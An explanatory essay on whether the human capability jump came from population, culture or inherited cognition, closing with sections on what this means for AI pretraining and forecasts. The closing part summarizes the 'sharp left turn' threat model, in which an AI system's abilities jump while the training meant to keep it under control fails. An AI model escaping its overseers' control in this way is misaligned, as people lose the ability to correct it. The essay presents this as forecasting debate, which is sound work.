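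Small populations can also lose skills by chance, for example if the only two people who can make a net both drown. Henrich objects that somebody should have reinvented such useful things in the thousands of years that followed. In his model, people may reinvent a tool repeatedly, but the skill deteriorates each time because learners have too few experts to choose from.

The main weakness of the Tasmanian case is that nobody has measured α or β. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by having people learn to make different tools. Until someone does, a defender of the model can explain the loss or survival of any skill by assuming it was hard or easy enough. Vaesen and three colleagues (2016) reject demographic explanations of Tasmania and of several earlier changes in technology. Defenders of those explanations replied that the critics had ignored findings linking population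 size to innovation and language complexity.

### Population density and modern behavior

A model that explains losses on a small island might also explain the first appearance of art and ornaments. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, simulated groups in which each child first learned from a parent, with the same kind of copying errors as in Henrich's model. The child could then learn from another, more skilled adult, most likely one who was far ahead. People also moved between groups, and more migration had the same effect as enlarging a single isolated group.

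The team then compared the model with genetic estimates of past population sizes. According to a summary by the blogger Dienekes (2009), population density was similar in sub-Saharan Africa, Europe and the Middle East when modern behavior first appeared in each region. The climate probably also reduced Africa's population at about the time such behavior temporarily disappeared there. Klein had used an African drought as evidence against demographic explanations, but the model's explanation of the losses requires a fall in population.

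The match between density and behavior is suggestive, but it involves only three regions. It also depends on when modern behavior first appeared in each. Even a good genetic estimate of density is not much use if it is for the wrong date, and excavators have since found older examples of modern behavior, such as the shell beads from North Africa.

According to the archaeology news site Stone Pages, Powell and colleagues argued only that modern behavior could have begun without a biological change in the brain, and did not rule one out. The press release, which Cognition and Culture's *Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* reproduces, suggested a stronger claim by crediting rising population density rather than greater brain power.

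### Changing the assumptions

In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), the philosopher Krist Vaesen tested whether these results depend on convenient assumptions. He first replaced the Gumbel distribution with a bell curve, which makes extremely skilled people rarer. Henrich's main result survived, but population size mattered less. With β at 1, a fall from 1,000 people to 100 reduces the expert's lead by 2.3 units under the Gumbel distribution, but by only about 0.9 under a bell curve with the same overall spread.

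Vaesen then changed the model's rule for whom people copy. Henrich assumes that everyone can identify the best person and learn from them. This is unrealistic, but it strengthens an argument about loss, because a group that loses a skill even when everyone copies the best person would lose it faster if they chose poorly. Powell and colleagues wanted to explain gain, and the assumption weakens that argument because a larger population may not help at all if people choose badly.

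In Vaesen's simulations, a larger population gave almost no benefit when learners copied a random adult, and none when they preferred to copy adults of typical skill. Even with the original rule, populations of 250 and 1,000 could sustain skills of about the same difficulty. Laboratory studies have found that people tend to copy both successful individuals and the majority, but nobody knows which tendency was stronger in the Upper Paleolithic.

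Vaesen also points out that a strong preference for copying the best may have required a cognitive advance. A learner has to judge who is better and perhaps wait for a good teacher instead of copying the first one available. If so, Powell and colleagues' model includes part of the cognitive change it was supposed to make unnecessary.

In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Adrien Querbes, Vaesen and Wybo Houkes questioned what it means for a skill to be complex. In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that people copy badly. Querbes and his colleagues instead defined complexity by how much the parts of a technique depend on each other. When they depend on each other heavily, as in the Levallois method, improving one part can ruin the whole technique.

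Simulations of techniques with up to 50 parts followed groups of 10 and 500 people for 100 generations. If learners have a 1 percent chance of copying each part wrongly, they make at least one mistake in a 50-part technique about 40 percent of the time. Most of the technique survives a mistake if its parts are independent, but if they depend heavily on one another, a single mistake can destroy everything earlier generations achieved.

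Larger groups did better with simple techniques but lost their consistent advantage as the parts of a technique became more interdependent. In the most difficult cases, groups of 10,000 did no better than groups of 10. One reason was that the best techniques were only slightly better than the rest, so learners often chose inferior teachers. When everyone could identify the best teacher, large groups kept their advantage in many more cases, though not when copying errors were frequent.

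These results do not refute Powell and colleagues, because nobody knows how interdependent the parts of the new skills were. Beads and bone points may have had few interdependent parts and still been hard to copy accurately. But if the parts were highly interdependent, a better understanding of how they worked together might have helped more than a larger population. Querbes and his colleagues leave open the possibility that such a cognitive change produced modern behavior.

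### Tests on toolkits and rock art

There are reasons to expect population size to matter even if Henrich's equation is wrong. As *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* notes, large populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose a skill by chance. The obvious test is whether larger societies have more tools.

Studies of whether larger populations have more kinds of tools and more complex ones have had mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing gear of ten island societies in Oceania at about the time of early European contact, and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Hawaii had by far the most people and also the most kinds of tools, but there were exceptions to the pattern. The Trobriand Islands had more people than Yap but fewer than half as many kinds of tools. Mark Collard and his colleagues studied foragers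 in western North America and found evidence that casts doubt on the link between population size and tools.

Islands may give clearer results because the sea limits whom people can learn from. Foragers on a continent can learn from neighboring groups, so the population of one named group may be a poor estimate of N. This could explain why the effect is hard to find among continental foragers. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since researchers can attribute a negative result to unrecorded contact.

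Walker, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, used the locations and dates of rock art, rather than tool counts, as evidence. In their model, a new craft spreads between communities like an infection, and a community can later lose it, for instance when the last person who knows it dies. If communities lose the craft faster than they pass it on, it disappears everywhere.

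Walker and colleagues assume that meetings between communities increase with the square root of population density. The critical density is then the square of the ratio of the forgetting rate to the transmission rate. If communities forget a craft twice as fast, its critical density is therefore four times as high. Under a simple proportional effect, by contrast, twice as many people would produce twice as much art at any density.

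To test this, the team divided the land into hexagons about 100 kilometers wide and time into 25-year periods, then used climate and genetic data to estimate the population of each hexagon in each period. A threshold of about 12 people per 100 square kilometers fit best. In the main analysis, 6 of the 119 sites with dated art (about 5 percent) were below it, compared with more than 40 percent of the places and periods without dated art. None of the 37 best-dated sites was below it.

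The threshold model fitted the full data much better than a proportional one. But 91 of the 119 sites are in Australia or in France, Spain and Portugal, and across the rest of the world the two models did about equally well. The latitude limits also excluded Sulawesi, which has the oldest dated cave art. The population estimates rely on climate, so places with higher estimated populations could have more art for other reasons, such as better preservation or a food supply that left people more time to paint. Walker and colleagues regard population density as at most a necessary condition for rock art, since parts of equatorial Africa probably had many people but have little or no reported rock art.

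Experiments can avoid these problems by varying group size directly. A 2024 review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, reports that solutions are more likely to improve over successive "generations" in larger groups and in groups whose members are only partly connected. Partial connection may help because separate teams try different approaches before they exchange ideas. The review also reports that teaching and language make accumulation more likely, as the models of fidelity predict. But all the participants have modern minds, so these experiments cannot show whether our ancestors crossed a threshold because their groups grew or because they became better learners.

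## Whether the jump can be divided between culture and cognition

In Henrich's equation, slightly better learning can have the same effect as a larger population. It may be impossible to split the capability jump into a share due to the brain and a share due to culture that add up to 100 percent. An old comparison, usually credited to the psychologist Donald Hebb, shows why. A rectangle 4 meters wide and 9 meters long has an area of 36 square meters, but nobody can say how many of those square meters are due to the width.

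Dividing the jump between culture and cognition is like dividing the difference in area between two rectangles. If one is 4 by 3 meters and the other 4 by 9, the difference in length explains the whole difference in area. If they are 2 by 3 and 4 by 9, both dimensions matter, and the split depends on which changes first. Widening the smaller rectangle first adds 6 square meters, and lengthening it then adds 24. Lengthening it first adds 12, and widening it then adds 18. In either order the width doubles and the length triples, but brains and culture may not simply multiply like this. If culture accumulates only above a threshold of transmission fidelity, the same improvement in learning could transform a population just below the threshold and do almost nothing for one far below it.

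It is therefore better to ask what made the difference between two stated populations or dates.

### Causes that changed and causes that did not

Planer and Pain make this question precise with the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. On this account, one thing causes another if, in some circumstances, changing the first would change the second, provided the change does not affect the second in any other way. A fire then has many causes, including the striking of a match and the oxygen in the room, and each is a potential difference maker. Only the striking was an actual difference maker, because it alone changed just before the fire started. A cause is specific if fine adjustments to it produce fine adjustments in the effect. The knob on a gas stove is a specific cause of the flame's height, but the match that lights the flame is not.

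Which cause changed between two cases is an objective fact, but the answer depends on which cases we compare. If someone can light a candle in a kitchen but not on the Moon, oxygen makes the difference.

Planer and Pain apply these distinctions to behavioral modernity. They offer the hypothesis in the last column as an illustration, not a finding.

| Kind of cause | Example with fire | Possible cause of behavioral modernity |
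|---|---|---|
| Potential difference maker only | Oxygen in the room | Inherited cognitive ability |
| Actual difference maker | Striking the match | Population density |
| Specific actual difference maker | Turning the gas knob | Risk of going hungry |

They leave open whether inherited ability changed during the relevant period. They rule out only that it was a specific actual difference maker, because inherited ability would then have had to rise and fall with the new behaviors. The role of population density is also uncertain. Human faces became less heavily built over the last 200,000 years, which some researchers connect with lower testosterone and more tolerance of other people. If that tolerance reflects crowding, then density rose steadily, which does not match the repeated appearance and disappearance of beads.

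The case for risk rests partly on climate, which has swung sharply between warm and cold for about 800,000 years. Mark Collard and his colleagues report that more than two-thirds of tests have failed to support the population hypothesis, and in several surveys of foragers, risk predicted toolkits better than population did. But these surveys mostly compare peoples living in different places, while the archaeological question is about change over time.

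The same distinctions help clarify a common defense of the cognitive explanation, that a genetic change was "necessary but not sufficient" for modern behavior. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects that this makes the explanation uninteresting. Planer and Pain point out that the phrase could mean two things. The ability may have been there all along, like the oxygen before a fire, or it may have changed at the time but needed another change as well, as lighting a gas burner takes both turning the knob and striking a match. Cognition helps explain why modern behavior appeared when it did only in the second case.

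### Three comparisons

Humans and chimpanzees differ in brain, culture and social life. All three may contribute to the gap in capability, and we can't tell how much each contributes. We can still test claims that one of them is enough to explain it. Migliano and Vinicius attribute chimpanzees' poor copying to dominance hierarchies, and note that young wild chimpanzees with tolerant mothers imitate infant care, using rocks as dolls. If hierarchy were the main obstacle today, an ape raised among patient, tolerant people should get close to human performance. Kanzi was raised among such people and did not get close. His case does not rule out Migliano and Vinicius's account of the past, in which social life changed first and better learning evolved in response.

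Many books and papers name a single thing that "made us human", such as fire, weapons, pair-bonding or shared childcare. Planer and Pain suspect that such claims are usually about one initial difference that put our ancestors on a separate path. That is possible, but our ancestors may already have differed from other apes in several relevant ways.

*Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals had brains of about the same size and made stone tools that took about as many steps, so comparing them removes the two most obvious differences. The remaining possible explanations include a subtler inherited change in the brain and a difference in social networks. Migliano and Vinicius cite ancient DNA suggesting that European hunter-gatherers of about 34,000 years ago lived with few close relatives and moved often between groups. Neanderthal genomes have little diversity, and some Neanderthals had closely related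 parents, which suggests that their groups were smaller and more isolated.

The evidence that social networks differed is therefore better than that for a difference in thinking. The laboratory effects of genes such as TKTL1 do not establish that thinking differed. But the people in the DNA study lived after the Neanderthals had disappeared, and the Neanderthals' small, isolated groups may have been partly a result of their decline.

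Culture is clearly the main actual difference maker between people of 40,000 years ago and people today. Natural selection has continued, but the inherited ability to learn languages, crafts and sciences seems to have been in place already. That ability was necessary for the change but explains very little of it. Nautilus reports that Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood go further, arguing that culture has overtaken genes as the leading force in human evolution because cultural practices now spread faster. Their argument concerns the present balance, so it would not establish which force led two million years ago, when culture changed far more slowly.

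### The cognitive niche

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that our ancestors prospered by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating. Nearly everything an animal eats except fruit comes from an organism with defenses. Deer run away, and many plants contain poisons. Such defenses evolve over many generations, but people can devise a trap or find a way to remove a poison within a lifetime.

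Pinker borrows an example from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. A group of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon filled an armadillo's burrow with smoke, but dug several holes without finding the animal. One man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow as far as it would go and twirled it, while the others put their ears to the ground to hear the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt. Pinker grants that the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge, but they improvised the rest.

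Pinker thinks that practical knowledge, language and cooperation evolved together and gradually, each making the others more valuable. He does not put reasoning before language or language before reasoning, although people often summarize the cognitive explanation as "reasoning and language came first". A person who teaches someone to fish loses nothing, unlike a person who gives away a fish. Language therefore lets people help others at little loss to themselves, and gives those others something to offer in return. Pinker denies that cultural evolution played a primary role, beyond what people ordinarily call history.

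He also offers an explanation of why foragers would have evolved minds capable of algebra. People reuse their reasoning about space and force for abstract subjects. We say that an inheritance "went to Fred" or that a light "went from green to red", as if the inheritance and the light had moved. On this account, people needed no new mental organ to do science, which fits the comparison between people of 40,000 years ago and people today.

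Pinker proposes testing his theory by checking whether genes that particularly affect intelligence, language or social behavior show signs of natural selection in the human line. One of his examples was FOXP2, but later work did not support the recent selective sweep reported for that gene. Even a long list of selected genes would not decide between his theory and the cultural explanation, because if tools and traditions made good learners more successful, selection would have favored many of the same genes. The test can count against the view that culture produced the whole jump while the mind stayed the same, but few people hold that view.

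### The cultural niche

Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but they base part of their case against the cognitive niche on an argument about copying. Defenders of the cognitive niche often treat copying as an easy way to spread what clever individuals discover. Boyd and colleagues reply that copying would not make a species any better at adapting just because it is easy.

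Suppose the right technique yields 10 units of food, and finding it takes effort equivalent to 4. Someone who learns alone gains 6. The first few people who copy gain almost 10, so copying spreads. But as it spreads, more people copy from others who also copied, and more of what they learn is out of date or suited to another place. Copying stops spreading when copiers get the right technique only 60 percent of the time, because they then also gain 6 on average. Everyone is now as well off as if nobody had copied. The numbers are invented, but the result holds in more realistic models.

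Culture helps the whole population only if it also improves the supply of good techniques. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. People can learn alone when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't. They can start from an inherited design, such as a decent bow, and make small improvements, which are easier to find than large ones. Or they can copy the most successful people and combine what they learn from several of them. An archer might copy the shape of one neighbor's bow and the sinew of another's, and end up with a better bow than either neighbor has without inventing anything.

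The two explanations can be tested by checking whether people know why their technologies work. Users should often know the reasons if technologies work mainly because clever people figured them out and shared their reasoning, but many should not if the technologies improved through selective copying. In Fiji, women avoid certain sea foods during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which reduces their risk of fish poisoning. They share these taboos but explain them quite differently, and they seem to pass on little information beyond the rules. Similarly, chili peppers probably protected people in the Americas from dangerous microbes in meat, although cooks did not know this and had to overcome an inborn dislike of the burning taste.

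Such cases are good evidence that people can keep up a practice without understanding why it works. They are weaker evidence about how the practice began, because someone may have noticed that a particular fish made pregnant women ill, and later generations may have kept the rule but forgotten the reason. The armadillo hunt shows people reasoning skillfully about a burrow, but it doesn't show that they could have survived in the Amazon without inherited knowledge.

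Boyd and colleagues also argued in 2011 that intelligence varies by degrees among animals, but that humans differ sharply from even their closest relatives in cultural learning. That would make culture the better candidate for what sets humans apart. The claim of a sharp difference looks less secure now, because some chimpanzees in Zambia have learned from others a technique that none of them had invented. The gap between what human culture and other animals' cultures have produced is still enormous, but it need not come from an equally large gap in the ability to learn from others.

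Boyd and colleagues also hold that some mental change had to come before know-how could accumulate. They say that the psychology of our distant ancestors did not permit cumulative culture, and that the evolution of a psychology that did was a key event. They differ from Pinker mainly about which mental change mattered most and how much of the brain's later growth was a response to culture.

### Brains and culture driving each other

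If culture changes which brains succeed, and those brains then produce more culture, dividing the result between culture and cognition makes even less sense than dividing a rectangle's area between its length and width. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, models such a loop. It proposes that natural selection enlarged brains because they store and manage useful information, whether animals discover it themselves or learn it from others. When animals learn mostly from others and copy well enough, the amount worth knowing can grow, which favors still larger brains. Muthukrishna's team calls this part of the argument the Cumulative Cultural Brain Hypothesis.

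The loop also requires enough food and care to raise large-brained children. Richerson and Boyd describe a "grey ceiling", the brain size at which a species would reproduce too slowly to avoid the risk of extinction. A mother who must feed slow-growing children alone can raise only a few, so help from other adults would have lifted the ceiling, as would the extra food from tools and cooking.

Comparisons among living species give some support. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* lists studies that link larger brains in primates to social learning, long lives, large groups and technical innovation, with related findings in whales and dolphins. But Richerson and Boyd note that brain size is also linked to individual learning, so the link is not specific to culture.

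Something other than culture could also have driven a runaway process. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* contrasts the cultural hypothesis with the idea that people evolved larger brains to outmaneuver one another. If everyone's rivals keep getting more cunning, selection can keep favoring cunning even when no useful knowledge accumulates. The speed of brain growth and its demands on the body therefore suggest some kind of feedback, but do not show that culture caused it.

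The loop was not inevitable either. *Homo naledi*, whose brain was not much larger than an ape's, was still living in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, long after related lineages had evolved much larger brains. If culture drove brain growth, something must have started the loop in some lineages but not others, or stopped it early in that of *H. naledi*.

### Thinking skills that people learn

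All these positions treat "cognition" as largely inherited. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that several distinctively human ways of thinking, including imitation, language and understanding other people's minds, are products of culture. In her view, genes provide modest starting points, such as friendlier temperaments, more attention to other people and more powerful general learning. Children then build the specialized skills through talk, games and instruction.

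Reading is the clearest example of culture changing cognition. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a brain region for reading, yet skilled readers all develop one in much the same place. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* gives a similar account, in which people develop reading, mathematics and the ability to attribute thoughts to others because earlier generations organized an environment that helps them learn.

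Some of the natural cases fit Heyes's account well. Deaf adults in Nicaragua got better at predicting what others believe as they learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and apes that grew up with people seem to imitate better than other apes. Home signers fit the account less well, since they order their gestures consistently but did not get that order from their parents. Heyes may therefore be right about reading and partly right about understanding minds, but wrong about how much of grammar people have to inherit from culture.

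Even a partial success would change the argument about excavated sites. Planer and Pain object to the idea of a cognitive ability that comes and goes, but they acknowledge that their objection does not apply to abilities that culture builds. A small band could lose a way of reasoning or teaching, just as the Polar Inuit lost the kayak. A patchy record could then reflect real changes in how people thought, without any change in their genes. The substantive question is whether people inherited the thinking skill through their genes or learned it from others, and whether to call the explanation cognitive or cultural would be mostly a matter of labels.

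### Which came first

In *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* (2013), the geneticist Simon Fisher and the science writer Matt Ridley question the usual assumption that a genetic change must have triggered modern behavior. A mutation that spread at about the same time could have spread because of the new behavior. Their clearest example, which Language Log's *Gene/culture co-evolution* quotes, is the ability to digest milk as an adult. The mutations responsible spread because people were already keeping animals for milk.

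Farming had other genetic effects. In *Gene-culture coevolution in the age of genomics* (2010), Richerson, Boyd and Henrich mention the sickle-cell variant, which protects against malaria, and extra copies of a gene for digesting starch. They think culture had profound genetic effects earlier in human history too, but acknowledge that their full extent is unknown.

Milk is an unusually favorable example for Fisher and Ridley, because a mutation for digesting milk in adulthood is of little use to people who have no milk. A mutation that improved memory might have helped almost any forager, with or without much culture. Their argument works better for traits that are useful only when there is a lot to learn, such as a longer childhood or finer control of the voice. It shows that finding a gene and a behavior that appeared at about the same time proves little about which caused the other, but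 it does not show that culture usually came first.

Milk also illustrates how we could tell whether a practice or a gene came first. Europeans used milk for thousands of years before the mutation became common. Different mutations with the same effect spread in Europe and East Africa, as we would expect if a shared practice favored whichever useful mutation happened to arise. Many Mongolian herders live largely on dairy foods, often fermented, although few carry such a mutation. For a brain gene, the corresponding evidence would be ancient DNA showing that people without the modern variant already made beads or complicated tools. Evidence that the gene came first would be a variant that became common before the new behavior, with the behavior then appearing wherever the variant spread but not among neighbors who lacked it.

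Ancient DNA probably doesn't survive from most of the period when the brain was growing, so researchers have to compare skulls with tools. If knowledge began to accumulate only 600,000 years ago, in the time of *Homo heidelbergensis*, roughly three-quarters of the growth in average braincase volume between *Australopithecus afarensis* and early *Homo sapiens* had already happened and needs another explanation. If handaxes were already a product of accumulated knowledge 1.76 million years ago, and their first makers had brains not much larger than those of *Homo habilis*, only about 15 percent of the growth had happened before knowledge began to accumulate. These averages are rough, and culture did not necessarily cause the growth that came after it. But it would be much more plausible that culture drove most of the brain's growth if there were well-dated tools from between those two dates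 that were too complicated for one person to invent.

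## What the answer implies for language-model pretraining

Some AI researchers see the human capability jump as a warning. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts that an AI system will at some point become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that the training meant to keep it under control will fail at the same time. He calls this the sharp left turn. His only real example is humans. People did not evolve to do rocket engineering, but they reached the Moon. Appetites for food and sex had led their ancestors to reproduce, and once people could reason well, they kept those appetites but invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

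The cause of the human jump matters mainly for the first half of this prediction, that ability will rise suddenly and broadly. Soares mentions the objection that humans may simply owe their power to culture, but he does not try to answer it.

### Pope's argument

In 2023 Quintin Pope developed that objection into an argument with six steps:

1. Brains learn far faster than natural selection changes genes.
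2. In other animals, death erases nearly everything a brain has learned, so each generation starts again with slightly different genes.
3. Human culture began to save part of what each generation learned, and the savings built up.
4. The human jump therefore came from ending an enormous waste, and not from a sudden improvement in individual brains.
5. AI developers do not waste learning on this scale.
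6. The human jump therefore gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

Pope also estimates the waste. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture passes on only 1 in 10,000 of the brain's updates, about 120,000 survive, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

Pope's figures for the update rate and the share of updates that culture saves are guesses, meant to be cautious. The calculation also treats one update in a brain as worth one generation of natural selection, an assumption nobody can check. But the conclusion could hold despite large errors. If culture saved only 1 update in 10 million, it would still be about 120 times faster than genes.

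A more serious problem is that the calculation counts what each generation passes on without subtracting what later generations lose or what everyone already knew. Every child learns to walk, for example, but those updates add nothing to what the species knows. From 600,000 years ago onward, the longest known toolmaking sequence grew by about one step every 55,000 years, or 2,750 of Pope's generations. Stone tools understate progress, but people who gained 100,000 useful updates per generation would surely have left clearer traces.

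The fifth step is that developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model. To repeat evolution's waste, they would have to train a vast number of models, delete them all, and keep only a slight adjustment to the design. Researchers have tried nested methods, in which an outer process tunes an inner learner, but in Pope's example the inner learner used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer process, far less than a billion times.

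Developers train each new model from scratch. Pope argues that reusing earlier training would save little computing power, because each leading model uses so much more than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest.

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new training data, for instance by running biological experiments faster than people can. Either would feed results back into training, somewhat as culture does. He expects a smaller relative jump than culture produced, because neither would suddenly release a learning process thousands of times faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general, because he thinks humans became capable in many fields by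 accumulating knowledge about each one, and an AI system would likewise need new data for each new field.

### A wider channel or a new kind of search

The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's account of other animals. Many animals pass things on without genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, mothers transmit useful microbes, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. Since such channels have evolved so often, Kulveit doubts that widening them could have offered an enormous benefit that no species used before humans. He also points to mirror neurons, which respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. They make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain, which he takes as a sign that monkeys could copy a great deal.

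The argument from mirror neurons is weak because a cell that responds to a movement doesn't necessarily help an animal reproduce it. Chimpanzees are more closely related to us than monkeys are, yet in the comparison with toddlers, they solved a problem after seeing a demonstration only 10 percent of the time.

Kulveit has a stronger argument when he warns against drawing conclusions about our ancestors from modern children. Children absorb knowledge remarkably well, but thousands of generations of life with culture may have made them that way. Similarly, we can't infer from Chihuahuas that their wolf ancestors succeeded by being small and harmless.

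In his alternative account, culture started a second evolutionary process. Ideas began to spread between minds faster than they died out, like an infection in an epidemic, and the more successful ones displaced the rest. Because this process ran across many brains and continued after they died, it could yield benefits that no single brain would have found, such as the use of fire and the division of labor.

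To illustrate the difference, Kulveit imagines a world where anyone who repeats one exact 128-bit string can cast a spell that raises their evolutionary fitness by half. The string is only about as long as 16 typed characters, so even a poor channel could carry it. But there are more than 10^38 possible strings, and a wider channel does not help anyone find the right one. Once someone finds it, the change is abrupt. He makes a similar point by comparing language to a modem, which lets the same old telephone wire carry far more data.

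He also suggests that wild apes might keep and benefit from sign language if people taught it to them. The signing chimpanzees provide a partial test. Washoe's adopted son learned signs from her, but being taught signs was not enough for the chimpanzees to develop a richer language.

Pope replied that the animal channels exist but are roughly saturated. Meerkats that learn to eat eggs can pass on the habit, but their young start no further ahead than they did. On a graph of knowledge against generations, a saturated channel raises the line without making it steeper, whereas human culture made it steeper because each generation could pass on more than it had received. Kulveit answered that the channels are not saturated. He thinks animals could probably pass on more but would gain too little from it, and that only humans crossed some threshold whose cause nobody has explained.

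The evidence from animals fits Pope's graph fairly well. Pigeons' routes stop improving, and chimpanzee tools have stayed simple. The graph shows that humans differ from other animals but doesn't explain why. A line could stay flat because the channel carries little information, because the learners can't use more information, or because no individual makes improvements worth passing on. Pope later said he had not set out to explain why humans in particular crossed the threshold, and accepted that other conditions may also have been necessary.

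That concession matters because his conclusion is conditional. He argues that forecasters should stop citing evolution if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump and that mechanism does not apply to AI. Kulveit denies that we understand the mechanism, and the archaeology supports him. Researchers still can't say whether larger populations, better language or slow changes in the brain allowed people to keep more of what they learned.

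### Whether the human jump is still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects to discarding the comparison even if Pope is right about the mechanism. He argues that if human abilities had risen slowly and steadily over millions of years, forecasters would surely have taken this as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so they cannot treat the opposite history as no evidence. He adds that few people would apply Pope's standard elsewhere, since it would rule out most historical comparisons whose causes we understand.

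The weight we give the human case should depend on how confident we are about its cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that intelligence generally increases in jumps. She thinks a human jump was 90 percent likely if it does and 60 percent likely if it doesn't. Learning that humans jumped should raise her estimate from 50 to 60 percent. But if she becomes convinced that culture made the jump 90 percent likely in either case, her estimate should stay at 50. These numbers are invented, but they show how both men can be partly right. A good cultural explanation weakens the evidence from the human case, but some of that evidence remains if we have doubts about the explanation.

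Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff closely resemble culture. AI systems that help train their successors are doing something like what people do when they work out how to teach their children. If many fast copies of a system could do a human researcher's work, he sees no reason research could not speed up by orders of magnitude. Evidence about prehistory can't settle this part of the disagreement, because it depends on what AI systems can do.

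### Stock, channel, process and learner

Pope and Kulveit both give culture a central role, but they mean different things by it. Culture includes a stock of existing knowledge, a channel that passes it on, and a continuing process that adds to it. All of these also need a learner that can absorb what it receives, and cognitive explanations usually attribute the jump to a change in that learner. The table compares each of these with what pretraining supplies.

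| Possible cause | Example from the human evidence | Does pretraining supply it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of knowledge | The Polar Inuit had no kayaks until visitors brought the design | Mostly | Text contains much of what people know, but not skills that nobody has written down |
| Channel that passes it on | Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a full language after they began to meet | Yes, from people to a model | One training run conveys a huge amount of text, but does not pass the model's own discoveries to later models |
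| Process that adds to it | Wheels became faster because each person could start from the best earlier attempt | No | Pretraining does not test a model's new ideas and build on the successful ones |
| Learner that absorbs it | Kanzi made far less of a human upbringing than a child does | In part | Pretraining produces a network that can use text, but how well it learns is a matter for tests |

The accumulated stock of knowledge is the clearest case. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes large models as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and compares them to print, libraries and markets. The internet had already put the products of writing and film into a form that machines can read. But a model keeps only an imperfect summary of its training text, and that text is incomplete. For example,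 the adze-makers of Langda may need ten years of practice to learn their craft, and no written account could replace that practice.

The culture recorded in text may also include ways of thinking. If Heyes is right that people learn some of their reasoning skills from one another, text could pass on some abilities that the cognitive explanation attributes to inherited brains. Deaf adults in Nicaragua got better at understanding other people's beliefs as their vocabulary grew, which is some evidence for this. But they already had human brains, so their case does not establish that language would do the same for a learner as different as a language model.

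Human knowledge grew because people passed it on repeatedly. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) examines whether humans had to be much better social learners than other animals, or whether a small difference in communication could become a large difference in knowledge over many generations. It derives a mathematical relationship between the value of the knowledge accumulated at any point and the limits on communication up to then. Pretraining, by contrast, is a single, very large transmission, and it becomes part of a chain only if developers train later models on knowledge that earlier models produced.

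An example that Kulveit gave in 2023 suggests that AI also loses some of what it learns. A user could explain something new to GPT-4, then open a new conversation and find that the information is gone. This closely resembles Pope's description of animals, whose learning disappears when they die. Developers can preserve the knowledge, but this takes the extra step of saving conversations and training later models on them. Pope's fifth premise is therefore stronger for what a model learns during training than for what it learns afterwards.

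Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that the largest omission from Pope's argument is the process that adds to knowledge. Byrnes divides cultural progress into generating and transmitting ideas, selecting the better ones, and building further ideas on those. He thinks Pope deals only with the first. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new information, because they can tell which ideas make sense and get better at doing so.

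A pretrained model benefits from selection that people have already done, since textbooks drop ideas that turned out to be wrong. Byrnes argues that the model does not then revise its own permanent knowledge in the same way. In early 2025, he judged that no publicly available model had all three parts of the process to any significant degree, though he allowed that unreleased models might be acquiring them. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a way to supplement pretraining with these parts, in which several models propose solutions, check one another's work and train on what passes.

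The human evidence supports Byrnes's insistence on selection. In Boyd and colleagues' food example, copying alone left nobody better off in the end. Farrell and colleagues write, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." But selection does not always require the good judgment that Byrnes emphasizes. People in the wheel experiment made progress without better understanding because they could see which wheel was fastest. Judgment matters more when results are slow or hidden, as when a cook leaves a little cyanide in manioc.

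This process also usually involves a group. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) draws on Henrich's work to argue that even an individual intelligence depends on collective conditions such as transmission and institutions. The argument is philosophical and adds no new evidence, but Henrich's model makes it more precise. In that model, progress comes from the rare learner who surpasses the expert, which requires learners to differ. A thousand copies of one AI system would therefore contribute less than a thousand different people if the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

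### Has pretraining already captured the jump?

If culture caused the human jump, a model trained on the written record may already have received the benefit. Whether that conclusion follows depends on which groups of humans we compare.

The inference works best for the difference between people of 40,000 years ago and people today. Their inherited abilities were probably much the same as ours, but what people know has changed enormously. A model trained on today's text has acquired much of what separates us from them, and it can make that gain only once. Even here, the inference assumes that the text contained the important knowledge and that the model learned it. It also leaves out the institutions that keep producing new knowledge.

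It works much less well for the difference between humans and chimpanzees. If the difference lies in the learner, as it does between Kanzi and a child, then access to human knowledge does not guarantee that a model can use it as people do.

The forum discussion *Is there a culture overhang* considers what might happen once a model has learned the stock of human culture. It opens by arguing that people have shaped culture to be easy for humans to learn, pass on and recombine. If AI systems learn in a similar way, they should quickly catch up with what people know and then have more trouble going beyond it.

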